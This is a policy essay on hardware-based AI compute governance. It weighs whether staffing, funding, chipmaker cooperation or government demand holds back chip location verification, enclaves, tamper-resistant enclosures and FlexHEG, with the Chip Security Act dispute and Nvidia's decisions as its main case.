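If chipmakers refused to cooperate, prototypes would work in the laboratory but not reach customers. Progress would come suddenly when a company changed its mind, without any new invention or burst of hiring.

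Without government demand, usable technology would go unused because nobody would have to adopt it. Work would pick up as a bill advanced and slow down if a government repealed a rule.

The patterns overlap. A job that stays open at $130,000 may mean that hardly anyone can do it, or that the employer can't pay enough. A chipmaker may cooperate only because it expects a law. The constraint can also change, as when a team that was waiting for a grant gets it and then can't hire.

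### Five cases

Nobody seems to have ranked these constraints case by case, so the fifth column of the table is a judgement.

| Work | Stage in December 2026 | Who did the engineering | What is missing | Likely main constraint | Do sources blame staffing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | Nvidia, and separately the builders of an H100 prototype | A public test against an owner who cheats; a legal requirement | Chipmaker's cooperation, now easing | No. Transformer describes industry opposition and weak political will |
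| Enclave-based reporting of chip use | Enclaves on sale; pilots with willing owners | Nvidia, Intel, AMD and a few start-ups | One proof for a whole cluster; a regulator who asks for it | Government demand | The link is inferred |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | On sale for small devices that guard keys; early work for AI servers | IBM, Private Machines, TamperSec | A case that can cool an AI chip and keep out a state | Engineers and money | The link is inferred from how few firms make them |
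| FlexHEG | Designs and some funded parts; no complete prototype | Petrie, Aarne and colleagues; Amodo Design; universities | A full-time team, more money, a willing hardware maker | Engineers and money, then cooperation | Partly. Chaver finds too few organisations that can build |
| Independent security testing of existing chips | Scattered studies; one 18-month project starting | Universities, IBM researchers, test laboratories | Documents, chips to break, steady pay for testers | Cooperation and money | Mostly no. Baker and colleagues blame companies' habits |

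Enclave-based reporting looks most like a technology without a customer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, also set reporting thresholds, while Britain tests models by voluntary agreement. Ansari found that all three governments relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A developer has little reason to pay for a proof that its regulator doesn't want. Nvidia did extend its enclaves from one GPU to several with the Blackwell generation, presumably because cloud customers wanted more privacy. If so, commercial demand got engineers working on a related problem without help from think tanks. Even with demand, a proof for 10,000 GPUs would take time, because nobody yet knows how to make one that a dishonest owner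 can't defeat.

The shortage of engineers explains most about enclosures, but even here it is only part of the explanation. IBM and Private Machines already employ people who have built top-rated devices. If a government ordered 50,000 sealed AI servers, both firms would presumably assign some of them to the work, and makers of payment terminals might bid as well. On that view, the specialists exist, but nobody has given their employers a reason to reassign them. But a government is unlikely to place such an order until someone has shown that the servers can be built, and a small non-profit that wants to show this has no access to IBM's engineers.

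FlexHEG has the same difficulty on a larger scale, and less money than it needs. Funders recommended $4.1 million in 2024, but Petrie and Aarne's lowest budget for a first version was $10 million. Longview's search for founders with long industry experience suggests that it expected people to be scarce too. A well-funded FlexHEG company that had failed to fill its jobs after a year of advertising would be good evidence of a shortage, but none is publicly known.

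Security testing needs rare skills, but the smartcard industry and universities already employ many of the people who have them. Those people lack access to design information. The researchers who reconstructed the H100's security design had to infer much of it from intercepted messages and patents, which was slow, and Nvidia could have documented it for them. Testers also have to destroy chips. At about $30,000 each, 20 H100s would cost $600,000, which is a lot for a university laboratory but almost nothing for Nvidia.

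The clearest complaint about staffing in this area is about paperwork. In April 2026, BIS gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries until the end of the year to apply for approved status, eight months longer than planned, because it needed more time to process applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that some observers saw this as a sign that the bureau was behind. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, said only that the extension preserved the status quo for those designers. More licensing officers might have prevented the delay, but more hardware-security engineers wouldn't have made much difference.

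### The dispute over feasibility

Location verification is the case with the most public evidence, because companies and legislators argued for 18 months about whether engineers could do it.

Shortly before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

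At the end of that month, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale. He pointed out that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or might belong to an intermediary with ties to China. He also argued that an owner could disable location pings or route them through other networks, and that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers carried on. He preferred better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers.

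In July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. They also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a Catch-22 because the associations opposed deployment and then cited its absence as a reason for doubt.

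In August, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued against any built-in control that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia said such a control would be a single point of failure, and that an attacker who learned to operate it could shut down hospital scanners or air-traffic systems that run on the same GPUs. It cited the Clipper chip as a precedent, because researchers had found fundamental flaws in it and its back door had undermined users' confidence. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But it accepted optional software under the user's control, such as tools for monitoring performance and reporting faults.

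A ping doesn't need a back door or a kill switch. As the Action Fund noted, the bill also states that it doesn't require mechanisms that hinder what a chip can do. Nvidia's argument therefore applied much more directly to offline licensing or FlexHEG than to the bill.

The company had reason to worry about what might come next. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the original bill also told the government to assess mechanisms that would check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. Foster said in November 2026 that he planned a stricter bill for the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. Chips sold in the United States would probably contain the same mechanism as exported ones, so the Center also warned that attackers who found a flaw in it might be able to locate chips in sensitive American facilities.

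By December 2025, Nvidia had built location verification software and demonstrated it privately, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) came out against the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, said that members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips.

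The industry was divided over the Act. In June, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of it, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected verification to bring faster export approvals and larger sales by reassuring everyone that buyers were following the rules.

Then, on 12 November, *MIT Technology Review* published Foster's account of private talks in which Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do what the Act required. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relayed the magazine's observation that this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. According to the Action Fund, Nvidia had earlier said that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", but that doesn't mean it agreed it could meet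 a legal deadline.

Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and was recalling conversations from memory. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but it fits the product that the company had already demonstrated. Foster also told the magazine that he had never asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, as Newsroom America reported. Their answer would have been more useful than another assurance that the technology worked.

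Foster and SIA may both be right. Nvidia's recent GPUs contain keys and attestation features that a smaller chipmaker's products may lack, so a requirement that Nvidia could meet with a software update might force another SIA member to redesign its chip. "Feasible" also had several meanings in this argument. Software can report the location of a chip whose owner cooperates. In March 2026 it was less clear whether software could do this for every covered chip without many false alarms, and it is still unclear whether it can catch a competent smuggler. SIA was fair to call the technology "untested" against smugglers, but "potentially infeasible" was a poor description of software that its largest member had already built.

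### What an outside test could have settled

Engineers could have answered parts of this dispute quickly. Hoefer's point about rerouted pings gets the physics backwards, because a detour only makes a chip look farther away. His point about who is renting the GPU in Singapore is valid, and better location checks won't resolve it.

Other parts needed an experiment. If an independent team had rented 100 GPUs in a dozen Asian data centres in the summer of 2025 and timed their signed replies for a month, it could have published how often the system wrongly flagged a compliant chip. That rate matters because, if the system flags one compliant chip in 1,000 and exporters have a million chips abroad, someone has to investigate 1,000 false alarms after every check. Renting the GPUs would have cost about $216,000, assuming a price of $3 an hour each (100 GPUs × 720 hours × $3).

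A group of attackers could then have taken over the host servers and tried to make a chip in one country pass for a chip in another. The test would have needed a network engineer, a cryptographer, a few people skilled at breaking into systems, and rental companies willing to turn on the GPUs' security features. It would not have covered attacks on the silicon, since rental companies don't let customers take GPUs apart, and it couldn't have validated the method at a global scale. But SIA would have struggled to keep calling the method untested, and if the attackers had succeeded, Congress would have known well before a House committee approved the bill in March 2026.

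It's less clear that better evidence would have changed the industry's position. Experts had already told Reuters in May 2025 that tracking was feasible, two months before the associations asked for a review, and Reuters reported on Nvidia's own software three months before SIA's statement. The committee passed the bill unanimously without waiting for a test. An outside test would probably have improved the bill's content more than its chances of passing. The June text leaves Commerce to decide whether pings are good enough, but a published error rate might have let Congress write a minimum standard into the law.

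### What changed at Nvidia

Nvidia had a working demonstration by the end of 2025, made a general release in May 2026 and introduced a requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November. The engineering was largely complete by May, so the November step was a decision about who had to use the technology.

The company made that decision under heavy political pressure. BIS's new rule on remote access had taken effect 11 days earlier, and the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Congress was also investigating Nvidia's business dealings and its chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December.

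Huang's account of chip smuggling had changed by then. In 2025 he said that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. As long as Nvidia saw no smuggling, it had no reason to impose a tool against it, however many engineers it employed.

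This pattern is what we would expect if a chipmaker's cooperation were the binding constraint. The leadership jobs that Nvidia announced alongside the requirement were in compliance, security and intelligence. Ordinary product development may explain part of the delay, since a careful company might test new software with volunteers for six months before requiring it. But that can't explain why Nvidia resisted endorsing the Act while telling a sponsor, if Foster is right, that it could comply.

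Two commercial motives are plausible. Foreign customers might distrust a chip that reports its location and buy from Chinese rivals such as Huawei instead. Chipmakers also earn money from chips that end up with smugglers. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it's profitable. This is a critic's accusation, and Nvidia can reply that smuggling has also brought it investigations and tighter rules.

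Governments can change these incentives without hiring engineers. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to run Fleet Intelligence if this helped it get approval for GPUs. He also worried that new rules would slow down business with honest customers. If buyers who accept tracking got their licences sooner, many of them would ask Nvidia for the software. In 2025, however, the White House was putting more weight on American companies' market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification only made sense if the government cared about restricting China's access to chips.

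Nvidia has confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but it wouldn't elaborate when Reuters asked whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Somebody outside the company will have to find out, which makes engineering skill more important. BIS and the think tanks have trouble hiring engineers who can do this work.

### A loss that hiring could not have prevented

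In August 2025, the Commerce Department cancelled about $7.4 billion in funding for Natcast, a non-profit that the previous administration had set up to run a chip research centre called the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The money came from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Commerce's stated reason was that the previous administration had created Natcast unlawfully.

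The sum is about 1,800 times the 2024 FlexHEG grants. Asad Ramzanali, a technology-policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the lost investments included workforce development, and asked Congress to keep funding such programmes. According to S&P Global, he expected the damage to appear slowly because research and training don't affect this year's factory output.

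Natcast's job was to strengthen the American chip industry, and nobody has shown that it planned any work on AI governance. Its loss therefore didn't directly stall any of the five cases. Natcast might have helped them by training engineers or giving small teams access to equipment, but that is a guess. The episode does show that a government can remove more research money in a day than governance funders could replace in decades. Natcast would have lost the funding even if it had filled every job. The episode also makes it harder to separate a lack of talent from a lack of money, because a training programme that Commerce cancels in 2025 may lead to a shortage of engineers in 2030.

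### The arguments over talent

The best argument for talent as the main constraint is that a shortage of engineers can be an underlying cause of the other three. Chipmakers can easily refuse a proposal when nobody outside the industry can contradict them, and governments rarely demand something that no one has shown to work. On this view, more engineers would produce the prototypes and tests that bring in grants, embarrass companies into cooperating and give legislators something to require. Location verification partly followed this course, since IAPS's proposal and the H100 prototype both existed well before Nvidia made tracking compulsory for anyone.

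Ansari gives this argument some support. He found that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists had written almost all the literature on governing AI through hardware, often without asking whether engineers could build the mechanisms, what they would cost or which attackers they would have to withstand. Hardware-security researchers seldom considered governance. A field like this may waste years on designs that an experienced engineer would have rejected in a week. It may also overlook good designs, which would not be counted as stalled projects because nobody proposed them.

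Ansari argues that governments can build rules into chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and that this period may end at about the time the harder mechanisms are ready. If so, it would be a mistake to wait until a government demands FlexHEG to start training the engineers, because the training alone takes years.

However, the only one of the five to become a widely used governance tool owes its success to engineers Nvidia already employed. Outsiders could have proposed a better protocol or found more flaws, but they couldn't have signed the firmware or required it of customers. Compute governance also needs so few extra engineers that one large grant could pay for them. If a funder could fix the problem with a few million dollars a year and hasn't, money or priorities may be a better explanation than the shortage. Even a fully staffed FlexHEG team would still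 face opposition from Nvidia, which objects on both principled and commercial grounds to controls that can stop a chip.

The hidden-shortage argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame almost any refusal by a company or government on the absence of an engineer to persuade them. The case of location verification limits this reasoning, since independent experts did speak up in May 2025 and the industry's associations opposed the bill anyway.

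Many of the people who call talent scarce also fund or recruit for the field. Chaver works for a funder that invites people to start new organisations, Longview gives grants, and 80,000 Hours advises people on careers. They see more applications and failed searches than anyone else, so their view deserves weight. But the part of the problem they see is also the part they can act on. A careers adviser can persuade an engineer to change jobs but can do very little about Nvidia's board. Ansari doesn't recruit for the field, but he is a computing researcher who sees too little engineering in it, and he offers to supply some in his paper.
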